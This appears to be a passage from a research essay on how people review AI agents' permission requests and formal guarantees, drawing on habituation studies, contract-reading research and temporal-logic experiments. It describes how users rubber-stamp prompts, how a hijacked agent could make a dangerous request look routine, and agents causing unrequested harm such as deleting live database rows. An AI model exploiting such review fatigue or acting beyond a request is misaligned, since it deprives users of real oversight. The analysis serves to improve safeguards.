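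Cookie banners are closer to approval requests, because they ask for permission rather than warn of danger. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, recruited people to install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw. Even without manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click was the most effective manipulation. Some people may have accepted deliberately, since plenty of people don't mind cookies, but we can't tell which ones from the click alone.

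*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. The researchers varied the cookie consent banner's position, number of choices and visual emphasis. They tracked whether visitors responded at all, because visitors can often ignore a banner and keep shopping. When an agent stops to wait for permission, the user has to respond before it will continue, and saying yes is the quickest way to restart it.

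### Habituation

Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated message, starts almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. In another scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues saw the same pattern with pictures of ordinary software, though the effect was stronger for warnings. They conclude that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness.

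In their 2018 paper *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell during each session, partly recovered overnight, and was lower at the end of the week than at the start.

The researchers also tested whether people's decisions got worse over time. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had secretly built, and each weekday they installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. Students could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps. On average, they saw fewer than five permission screens a day. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps, but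 by the end of the three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected only 55%.

At least part of the decline in the first group was probably habituation, though the students might also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. A second group, whose screens kept changing in appearance, was still rejecting 76% at the end. The new colours and animations did not make the apps more dangerous, so students who had concluded that the apps were safe had no reason to respond to them. The first group's attention faded even though more than a third of the screens contained a forbidden permission, which gave the students regular practice at saying no.

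### Interruption

People also miss requests because they are busy with something else. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied security messages that interrupt another task. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, a summary from the researchers' business school, BYU Marriott, reports that 87% of people disregarded a message that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid more attention when it appeared after a video or while they waited for a page to load. Williams describes exploratory research on fake software updates in which people were more likely to accept a fraudulent message if it interrupted a demanding memory task.

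Interruption can keep people from reading even a message they have never seen before, so it is a separate problem from habituation. It also depends on what the user is doing. Someone who asks an agent to email Bob and then watches the screen isn't really interrupted when the request appears, but someone who has gone back to writing a budget is, and may click yes to get back to it.

### A sensible guess

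Sometimes people skip a request because they have good reason to think it is harmless. Certificate warnings often appear because a website's owner has made a mistake, and Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. They accept that clicking through such warnings may be safe and rational. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time, the highest rate for any certificate error, compared with 57% for expired certificates. Half of the clicks on the most common error came within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue, but people who had learned which warnings were usually false would behave similarly.

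Approving requests without reading them can save an agent's user a lot of time. Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous and that reading a request properly takes ten seconds. The user would spend almost three hours reading for each dangerous request they met. That is well worth the time if a dangerous request could send the company's customer records to a stranger, but not if the worst it could do is leave a folder untidy. A user who skips the reading is also assuming that a request is safe because earlier ones were, and a hijacked agent can make a dangerous request look exactly like those earlier ones.

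Reading a request may also be pointless because it doesn't contain the information the user needs. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. A formal guarantee has a clear advantage here because it describes a program's effects, which a command often doesn't.

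The causes need different remedies. Varying the design of requests may slow habituation, and better timing may reduce interruptions, but neither would give users a reason to read a hundred harmless requests. Felt and colleagues recommended not showing warnings for permissions without clear risks, because people who see many such warnings learn to treat every warning as unimportant.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

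In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on approval requests from a coding agent. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

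Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated reviewer, the "auto mode" of the title, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110 commands, about a tenth of the total.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but it could also be that testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, which could also have affected the result.

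Habituation during the session can't explain why roughly 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning, even if it explains the whole drop. Some testers may have spent years clicking through similar prompts. Others may have wanted to finish a paid task or failed to recognise the danger. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting.

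That last possibility makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers were not using their own code or working on real projects, so they had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. They argue that such settings inflate the rate at which people ignore warnings. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

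Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify sending most prompts to its automated reviewer by default. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour. Willison also points out that the reviewer missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

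The result for human testers is consistent with earlier work. Vance and colleagues review a 2013 online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### What people do in their own projects

Anthropic's records come from real use rather than an artificial setting, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. It may be, but someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if 97% were fine. We can't tell from an approval rate whether users are rubber-stamping (approving without an examination that could have led to refusal) unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal.

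Users' settings are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is almost as broad because it lets the agent run any Python program. These settings are what one would expect from consent fatigue, the loss of care that comes from being asked to agree too often. They also make the 97% more worrying, because many of the most routine requests no longer reach the user.

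Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Still, manual approval did not prevent these harms, which occurred in real projects.

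*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This suggests that people who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful in another. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Knowing about the risk evidently doesn't make people read the prompts, although the survey can't show why. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and see more prompts.

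Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who has said yes twenty times may be tired of being asked. If the software then stopped asking, it would be treating that fatigue as permanent permission.

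### What an approval tells us

Suppose a company keeps a record of every approval and wants to know how reassuring those records are. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of danger after approval = odds of danger before × (share of dangerous requests approved ÷ share of ordinary requests approved)

In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86.4% of dangerous requests. If they approve 97% of ordinary requests, a dangerous request is about 0.89 times as likely to be approved as an ordinary one (0.864 ÷ 0.97). Approval therefore lowers the odds that a request is dangerous by only about 11%.

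If an agent made 10,000 requests and 100 of them were dangerous, users would approve about 86 of the dangerous requests and 9,603 of the others. The share of dangerous requests would fall from 1% before review to 0.89% among those approved. If users rejected 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and still approved 9,603 of the others, the share would fall to about 0.1%.

A refusal is better evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 0.136 ÷ 0.03, or about 4.5. But users in this example would still refuse about 14 dangerous requests and 297 harmless ones, so most refusals would be false alarms.

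The two percentages come from different groups. The 86.4% describes paid testers in a test environment, while the 97% describes customers doing their own work and covers all their prompts, including any dangerous ones. The 97% hardly affects the conclusion, because even if people approved every ordinary request, an unsafe approval rate of 86.4% would still give a fraction of 0.864. The unsafe approval rate matters much more, and it could well be lower when people's own files are at stake. If developers working on their own projects approved only half of the dangerous requests, an approval would roughly halve the odds that a request was dangerous, which would be useful but still a weak basis for letting an agent do something irreversible.

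### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. These plans are outlines in ordinary language rather than checkable programs like ClauZ3's. Users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same users who seem to approve almost every command with little scrutiny evidently read plans closely enough to find something they dislike.

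There are several likely reasons. Plans are much rarer than commands, so users have less chance to get used to them. A plan also arrives before the work has begun, when the user is probably still thinking about the task, and sending it back wastes little of the agent's effort. A command in the middle of a long job has none of these advantages, and it may also be hard to judge on its own because the user has to remember what the agent was trying to do.

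People can also reject a plan to improve it. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Only the last of these is overreach, and even that may be annoying without being dangerous. A user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong database has read it and made a real choice, but might not notice a step that copies the database to a public server. The 39% is therefore good evidence of attention, but it doesn't show how many dangerous plans people would catch. To find that out, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

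Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If a user rejects a single command, the agent may try to reach the same result another way. Rejecting a plan lets the user object to the approach itself, which gives them more reason to read the plan.

An agent contract shares some of a plan's advantages. The user sees it once per task, before the program sends anything, and can ask for a revision if it is too vague. But it looks more like a command. Only the addresses in `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` change from one task to the next, and the user has little else to improve. Someone who has approved forty such lines and then sees one with `mallory@example.com` after Bob's address is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

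## Do plain-language summaries help people understand legal contracts?

Clearer wording might help users a lot, but only if they read it. Legal contracts are the best place to test this, because companies have for decades asked people to accept long binding documents through something shorter, such as a summary, a notice or a checkbox beside a link. Researchers have measured whether people open the full text, whether they understand it, and whether they choose differently as a result. A summary can improve one of these outcomes without changing the others.

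### Opening the text

Few people open a contract if they can accept it without doing so. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The researchers were testing a common defence of standard forms, that sellers have to offer fair terms to keep the minority of buyers who read them, and they found very few such buyers.

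Showing people a contract doesn't make them read it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Everyone had to view the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

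In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted. That figure alone doesn't prove that people hadn't read the clause, since anyone who noticed it could safely assume that no website would enforce it. The participants also thought they were trying out a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful.

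In the first experiment, people who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted. Reading may have led some of them to refuse, or wary people may both read more and refuse more.

### Reading the clause and getting it wrong

Length is an obvious reason not to read a contract. *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for American insurance regulators, describes a California homeowner's policy that is 91 pages long and would take an average adult more than two hours to read. The policy defines "dwelling" on page 16 and replaces that definition on page 82, with no page reference connecting the two.

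*Read but Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,440 American homeowners whether a typical insurance policy would pay for the losses described in the study. About 60% of them also saw the relevant clause from the country's most common template next to the question, so they didn't have to read a whole policy. The four clauses totalled 756 words, and each settled its questions unambiguously. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly and the percentage who were very or extremely confident, adjusted for differences between the groups.

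| What happened | Does the policy pay? | Correct without clause | Correct with clause | Confident without clause | Confident with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages house | No | 39 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62 | 37 | 46 | 55 |
| Deck collapses, owner knew of termites | No | 58 | 60 | 38 | 60 |
| Deck collapses, owner didn't know | Yes | 40 | 70 | 32 | 57 |
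| Customer of home business slips | No | 48 | 64 | 36 | 46 |
| Guest slips | Yes | 52 | 66 | 39 | 46 |
| Faulty switch starts a fire | Yes | 53 | 21 | 40 | 41 |

Seeing the clause improved readers' answers in four of the situations, made no real difference in one, and made their answers much worse in two. Even where it helped most, more than a quarter of readers still got the answer wrong.

Both earthquake questions came with the same clause. It begins by excluding damage from "earth movement", which includes earthquakes, and adds at the end that the insurer will pay for a fire that results. Someone who stops at the exclusion will correctly say that the cracked walls aren't covered, but will wrongly say the same about the fire. Schwarcz and colleagues call this a partial-reading or partial-understanding problem. They can't tell which it is, because people who read the last line but didn't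 understand it would have given the same answers as people who never reached it.

In the faulty switch case, the owner had seen the switch spark, decided not to use it, and later forgot. The policy excludes "neglect", but defines it as failing to protect the property at and after the time of the loss. Most readers seem to have relied on the word's everyday meaning instead.

The clause also made people more confident in six of the seven situations, including the earthquake fire, where it made them less accurate. Confident people were still right more often than unconfident ones in nearly every comparison, but a rise in confidence wasn't a good sign that the clause had helped. Experience didn't reliably help either. The researchers identified 170 "sophisticated" respondents, who had degrees and said they had read and understood their own policies. They found almost no significant difference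 between this group and everyone else, though with so few people they could have missed a modest advantage.

Insurance policies may be unusually bad in this respect because they so often grant cover, take some of it away and then give part of it back. But ordinary sentences can be hard to understand too. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analysed about ten million words of contracts and found high rates of rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses. Even experienced readers remembered and understood passages with these features less well.

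Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall the most. Such a clause sits in the middle of another one, as in "Emails that a program that the user approved sends go only to Bob." The reader has to keep both "emails" and "a program" in mind while waiting for their verbs. "The user approved a program. It sends emails only to Bob" has the same content without that demand on memory. Much of the difficulty lies in the sentences, so a competent editor can remove it when writing a summary. Lawyers, too, overwhelmingly preferred plain English in a follow-up study that MIT described.

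### Shorter and plainer versions

Simplifying a contract's wording seems to help people who are trying to understand it. In a 1994 experiment by Masson and Waldron, summarised by Schwarcz and colleagues, university students and clerical staff answered questions about extracts from a mortgage, a lease and other contracts. Even the best performers got only about half the questions right with the original wording and about two-thirds with a simplified version.

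The most encouraging results for summaries come from *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), which describes six experiments by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, for the UK government. In the first, 1,812 people saw a checkout page for a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about the shop's terms. People who could reach the terms only through a link averaged 3.4 correct answers. A summary of four key terms with icons raised that score by 34%, and a question-and-answer summary raised it by 36%.

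A third version had no summary. It displayed the full terms in a scrollable box on the page, and the score rose by 26%. So showing people the unchanged contract without requiring a click achieved most of the gain that the summaries did.

The summaries mainly taught people about the highlighted terms, on which scores were 81% higher than with the link alone. On the other terms, the scroll box raised scores by 15% and the question-and-answer summary by 8%, while the icon summary made no significant difference. Neither summary changed how many people opened the full terms. None of the three designs changed people's interest in shopping there, the closest the experiment came to measuring choice.

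The Behavioural Insights Team told these participants to expect questions and paid them about 10p for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to read that shoppers lack. Even so, those who read the best version answered a little over half of the questions correctly.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) used a less artificial task. A market research firm surveyed people about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which one would expect them to care about privacy, and randomly varied the format of the accompanying privacy notice. Simplifying the notice according to best practices had little or no effect on how well people understood it, how much they were willing to reveal, or what rights they expected to have. Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their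 views. They therefore circulated a draft before collecting the data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

### Summaries linked to the clauses

These weak results might be due to the summaries being separate from the text. Huang, August and Sundaram (2026), in *TermSight*, tested a reading tool of the same name that displays summaries beside the original. It uses a language model to break a website's terms of service into one-sentence summaries of up to twelve words, coloured red if a clause favours the company and green if it favours the user. Clicking on a summary takes the reader to the clause it came from. Readers can also call up definitions of difficult phrases and short scenarios that show what a phrase could mean in practice.

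Twenty people each spent ten minutes reading one set of terms with TermSight and ten minutes reading another with an ordinary interface. They rated TermSight higher on all seven measures of their experience, including how well they felt they had understood the terms and how willing they would be to read such terms again. Nineteen of the twenty preferred it. But on six questions about what they had read, they averaged 2.00 correct answers with TermSight and 2.15 without it.

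The study had only twenty participants, so it can't rule out a modest gain or loss. The questions were also hard, because Huang and colleagues wrote them so that readers would need the original text to answer fully. They suggest that the summaries may have drawn attention away from that text, or that twelve words were too few. They also point to the volume of material. In one set of terms, TermSight marked 172 of the 759 summaries as relevant to the reader, and only six of those were needed for the questions.

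This probably explains much of the difference from the T-shirt experiment, where four highlighted terms covered a good part of the test. A summary works well when it can contain nearly everything the reader needs to know. Otherwise it can only direct readers to the full text, which is still too long.

TermSight did get people to look at the original text. Participants clicked from a summary to its clause 17 times on average, and ten also read a clause first and then used the summary to check their understanding. Six said they tested the tool at the start by comparing its summaries with the clauses. One of them found the summaries good and relied on them for the rest of the session. Relying on summaries after an early check is a sensible way to save effort, but the check wouldn't reveal whether a later summary contradicts its clause.

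Asking users whether they understood an approval screen may not show whether they did. TermSight's readers felt better informed but scored no higher. The insurance clauses had a similar effect on confidence, and leases apparently do too. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which about 70% of tenants found most of their lease "fairly easy to understand", but only about half could answer simple questions about it. The Behavioural Insights Team had the same concern, and from its third experiment onwards it asked people how confident they were before testing them.

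### Asking people to explain it back

Medicine has tried harder than any other field to help people understand what they are agreeing to, because doctors and researchers need valid consent. In a 2004 review of trials with research volunteers, Flory and Emanuel found that videos and improved consent forms had only limited success. Having a member of the research team or a neutral educator spend more time talking with each person seemed to work best. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes also raised scores, though some of that gain may have been memorisation, since the final test could resemble the quiz.

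In a method clinicians call "teach-back" or "repeat back", the doctor describes the operation and asks the patient to say in their own words what will happen and what could go wrong. If the patient leaves out a risk or gets it wrong, the doctor explains that part again and asks once more. Fink and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 575 patients awaiting surgery at American veterans' hospitals. Patients who explained the operation back scored about 71% on a test of understanding, compared with 68% for patients who went through the usual process.

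Three percentage points is a small gain for the time it takes a doctor. But the average may understate the method's value, because the method can reveal a particular person's misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it, which no form can do. If someone had asked the insurance readers to explain the earthquake clause, those who stopped at "earth movement" would have said that the fire wasn't covered, and the listener could have pointed them to the last line. Patients do have to use their own words, though. Someone who reads "only Bob" and repeats it hasn't shown that they know the program could send Bob forty emails.

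Better understanding may not change what people decide. At *Putting Disclosures to the Test*, a 2016 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop, Krishnamurti presented early results on a more patient-centred consent process. According to the FTC slides, people engaged with it far more, but there were "no differences" in critical decision factors. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a study in which people who received a readable car insurance policy expected a larger payout than people who received a harder-to-read version, but were no more likely to dispute the insurer's refusal to pay.

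People may understand a decision better and still have good reason to make the same choice. For example, a patient who fully understands an operation may still want it. To find out whether understanding improves choices, researchers need cases where an informed person would clearly choose differently, and most of these studies didn't include any.

### Does mandated disclosure fail?

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to inform people usually fail, and that better drafting won't fix them. Disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies explain them well, and people notice, understand and use the explanation. People also get too many disclosures to study them all, even if each one is short, and many would rather not make the decision at all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that shortening the description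 of a complicated choice doesn't make the choice simpler. In their view, lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody.

Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress that simplification had "been tried for decades and failed", and that legislators who wanted to protect people's data should look for other kinds of rule.

The argument has the structure of a product. Applied to an agent contract that the user ought to refuse, it is

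chance of refusal = chance of looking × chance of understanding, having looked × chance of acting on it, having understood

Suppose that 20% of users look at the guarantee, 70% of those understand it, and 90% of those who understand refuse. Then 12.6% of bad agent contracts meet a refusal. A perfect summary would raise the middle figure to 100% and the result to only 18%. If people aren't looking, most of the effort that goes into wording is wasted. (The formula ignores people who refuse for some other reason.)

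Critics can reply that none of these figures is fixed. The T-shirt experiment showed that layout alone can raise understanding by a quarter. Timing also matters. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wulf and Seizov in which people understood simplified terms best when they had already made the purchase and were in a dispute with the seller, and so had a question they wanted the contract to answer. Feedback helps modestly in medicine. The FTC accepts that bad disclosures can confuse or distract people, so it urges companies to test their disclosures.

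In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), Ayres and Schwartz abandon the idea that people should read everything and propose a compromise. Sellers would find out what customers already expect, and could enforce a term less favourable than that only if they had put it in a standard warning box, with the most important such terms first. This directs readers' limited attention to the terms most likely to undermine their consent. Others would have software read the contract, and Schwarcz and colleagues discuss AI "smart readers" that explain terms to consumers.

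The critics of disclosure make the stronger case about the long notices companies now use. Their case against simplification is weaker, because the results depend heavily on what people are reading and why. Simplified text helped people little when they were filling in a survey, but it helped quite a lot when they had four terms to learn and a reason to learn them.

### From a house policy to an email

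The guarantee `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` is closer to the T-shirt than to the 91-page policy. It fits on one line, so a screen can display it without a link and a summary can include all of it. TermSight's readers struggled with too many clauses that might matter, which is hardly a problem here.

The user also has a concrete question in mind. Someone who has just asked an agent to email Bob wants to know who will get the email, while homeowners have to imagine a fire that may never happen. The user's situation is closer to the dispute in Wulf and Seizov's experiment, where understanding was best. And a ClauZ3 user can act on the answer by sending the request back and asking for a narrower promise. People who dislike a website's terms usually have to accept them or go without, which may be one reason why understanding the terms so rarely changes their choice.

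The exact meaning of a formal guarantee prevents arguments in court about what it covers, but it doesn't ensure that people understand it. The insurance clauses were unambiguous too, and most people who read about the faulty switch still got the answer wrong. A formal vocabulary is full of words like "neglect", which have an everyday meaning and a definition somewhere else. A longer guarantee could also repeat the problem with the earthquake clause. It might forbid email to anyone outside the company, except in reply to a message, unless the reply has an attachment. The prover would handle all three layers correctly every time, but a reader who stopped after the first would think that no email could leave the company, and would probably feel more confident for having read the guarantee.

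The greatest difference is how often the requests arrive. A homeowner renews a policy once a year and a patient may have a few operations in a lifetime, so either can spend ten minutes on a careful explanation. If an agent's user received 40 requests a day and spent 30 seconds explaining each one back, that would take 20 minutes a day, and by the second week the explanations would probably be as automatic as the clicks they replaced. The user also wouldn't be paid 10p for each correct answer.

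## Can people work out what a formal guarantee allows?

The earthquake clause that homeowners misread was written in English, whereas an agent contract is written in formal statements that each have one exact meaning. Many researchers have assumed that this precision makes formal statements easy for people to check. The few who tested the assumption found that people with some training can say fairly well what a formula means, but are much worse at working out what a machine could do under it.

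### Looking for the bad case

The prover and the user check different things. Write Runs(P) for everything the program P could do, Allowed(G) for everything the guarantee G permits, and Acceptable for everything the user could live with. The prover establishes the first of these lines, and the user has to judge the second (⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second):

Runs(P) ⊆ Allowed(G)

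Allowed(G) ⊆ Acceptable

If both are true, everything the program could do is acceptable. But the second line covers much more than the plan. For `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])`, Allowed(G) includes sending Bob the polite report the agent has planned, forty copies of it, or an insulting version, as well as sending no email at all.

Most people would probably check a guarantee by thinking of something they want and seeing whether the guarantee allows it. However many examples they try, this only shows that Allowed(G) and Acceptable overlap. A bad guarantee usually passes this test too, since it permits good behaviour along with bad. To find the fault, a reader has to imagine something they don't want and check whether the guarantee rules it out, because permitting even one such case makes the guarantee too loose.

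People also can't go through the cases one by one. A robot that can stay still or move in one of four directions at each step has 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible paths of twenty steps. The reader has to reason about whole groups of paths at once, as the prover does.

### A game of capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a simple version of this task. STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Participants saw a grid game in which a blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into red players, who never moved. They also saw a specification, a formal statement of the rules that the blue team's plans would follow, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win.

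A simplified specification of this kind might read:

F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ G[0,20](not next to a red player)

F means "at some point", G means "always", ∧ means "and", and the brackets give the time steps. The formula requires the robot to be at the flag at some step from 0 to 20 and not to be next to a red player at any of those steps. This doesn't guarantee a win, though it sounds like a description of one. Every quick, safe win fits the formula, but it also permits a robot that reaches the flag and stays there.

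The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. For each case, they answered that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed the blue team to lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

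Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average about 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed the blue team to lose. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that it may have arisen because people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The bias is especially bad for approvals, because people tend to misjudge the guarantees they most need to refuse.

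The specifications were written as raw formulas, decision trees, or literal English that put each condition on its own line and indented nested conditions. Participants tended to prefer the English, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but the English made no measurable difference to their accuracy. With 1,860 judgements, the study would probably have detected a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

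With a literal English translation, readers don't have to remember that G means "always". But the translation doesn't reveal the robot that sits on the flag, because it permits that robot just as the formula does. A plain-language summary that only restates a guarantee would have the same limitation, even if it were entirely accurate.

People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28), though some who knew the field well still did badly. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A user who asks an expert friend to check a guarantee therefore shouldn't rely much on how confident the friend sounds.

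Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Playing out the rules

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they try out the rules instead of only reading them. In a similar game, 55 people each judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot. To answer "valid" they drew three winning paths that obeyed the specification, and to answer "invalid" they drew one losing path that obeyed it. Software told one of these two groups whether each path obeyed the specification.

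Average accuracy was 65%. It didn't differ significantly between the groups, although those who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. These figures exclude eight people who had clearly given up. The score is higher than the 45% in the earlier study, but guessing between two answers would give 50%. The specifications were also longer, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

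This time people did no worse on the invalid specifications. That is evidence against the affirmation bias being a fixed feature of how people read formulas, but the rules of the experiment may have weakened the bias. Two of the three groups had to draw three paths to say yes and only one to say no, so saying yes was no longer easier, whereas it normally is on an approval screen. The study was also smaller, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

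When people wrongly called a bad specification valid, the paths they had drawn usually satisfied it. They had understood the rules and applied them correctly, but only to the cases where the robot won. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may even have fixed people's attention on a small part of what the rules allowed.

One participant reported imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught, then checking whether the rules would allow that. Users could read an agent contract similarly, by asking what an agent that wished them harm could do without breaking its promise. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling users to do this helps.

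### Saying what a formula means

Other experiments used a different task and had better results. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which is similar to STL but has no numerical time limits. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist briefly introduced LTL and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

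They asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas. Their main groups were 57 students on an applied logic course in 2021, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students from the 2022 course. Every group was better at reading formulas than writing them. The table compares these results with those from the two game experiments and from a 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues summarise. The 2014 study tested students on a specification course who were learning Z, an older formal language for describing software.

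| Task | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether every permitted plan wins (three answers) | 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods | 45% |
| Judge whether every permitted plan wins (two answers) | 55 people, mostly from the general public | 65% |
| Put an LTL formula into English | Students 2021 / researchers / students 2022 | 77% / 85% / 76% |
| Write an LTL formula from English | Students 2021 / researchers / students 2022 | 53% / 72% / 53% |
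| Interpret symbols / implications / incomplete operations in Z | Students on a specification course | 89% / 79% / 63% |

Training explains part of the gap. Everyone in the lower three rows had studied formal logic of some kind, and the students were taking a course on it. But the task matters at least as much. Translating a formula requires knowing what it states, while judging a specification in the game also requires working out what follows from it on a particular map, for every path it permits. In Z, too, scores fell as the questions moved from recognising symbols to reasoning with them.

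Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, a task of intermediate difficulty. People mostly did well. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, sequences that broke the formula tended to give more trouble than sequences that satisfied it. This suggests that even trained people show the affirmation bias when judging a single case. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, a 2026 paper, takes advantage of the easier task of judging sequences by building a formula from the answers of a person who only has to label them and reply to plain-language questions.

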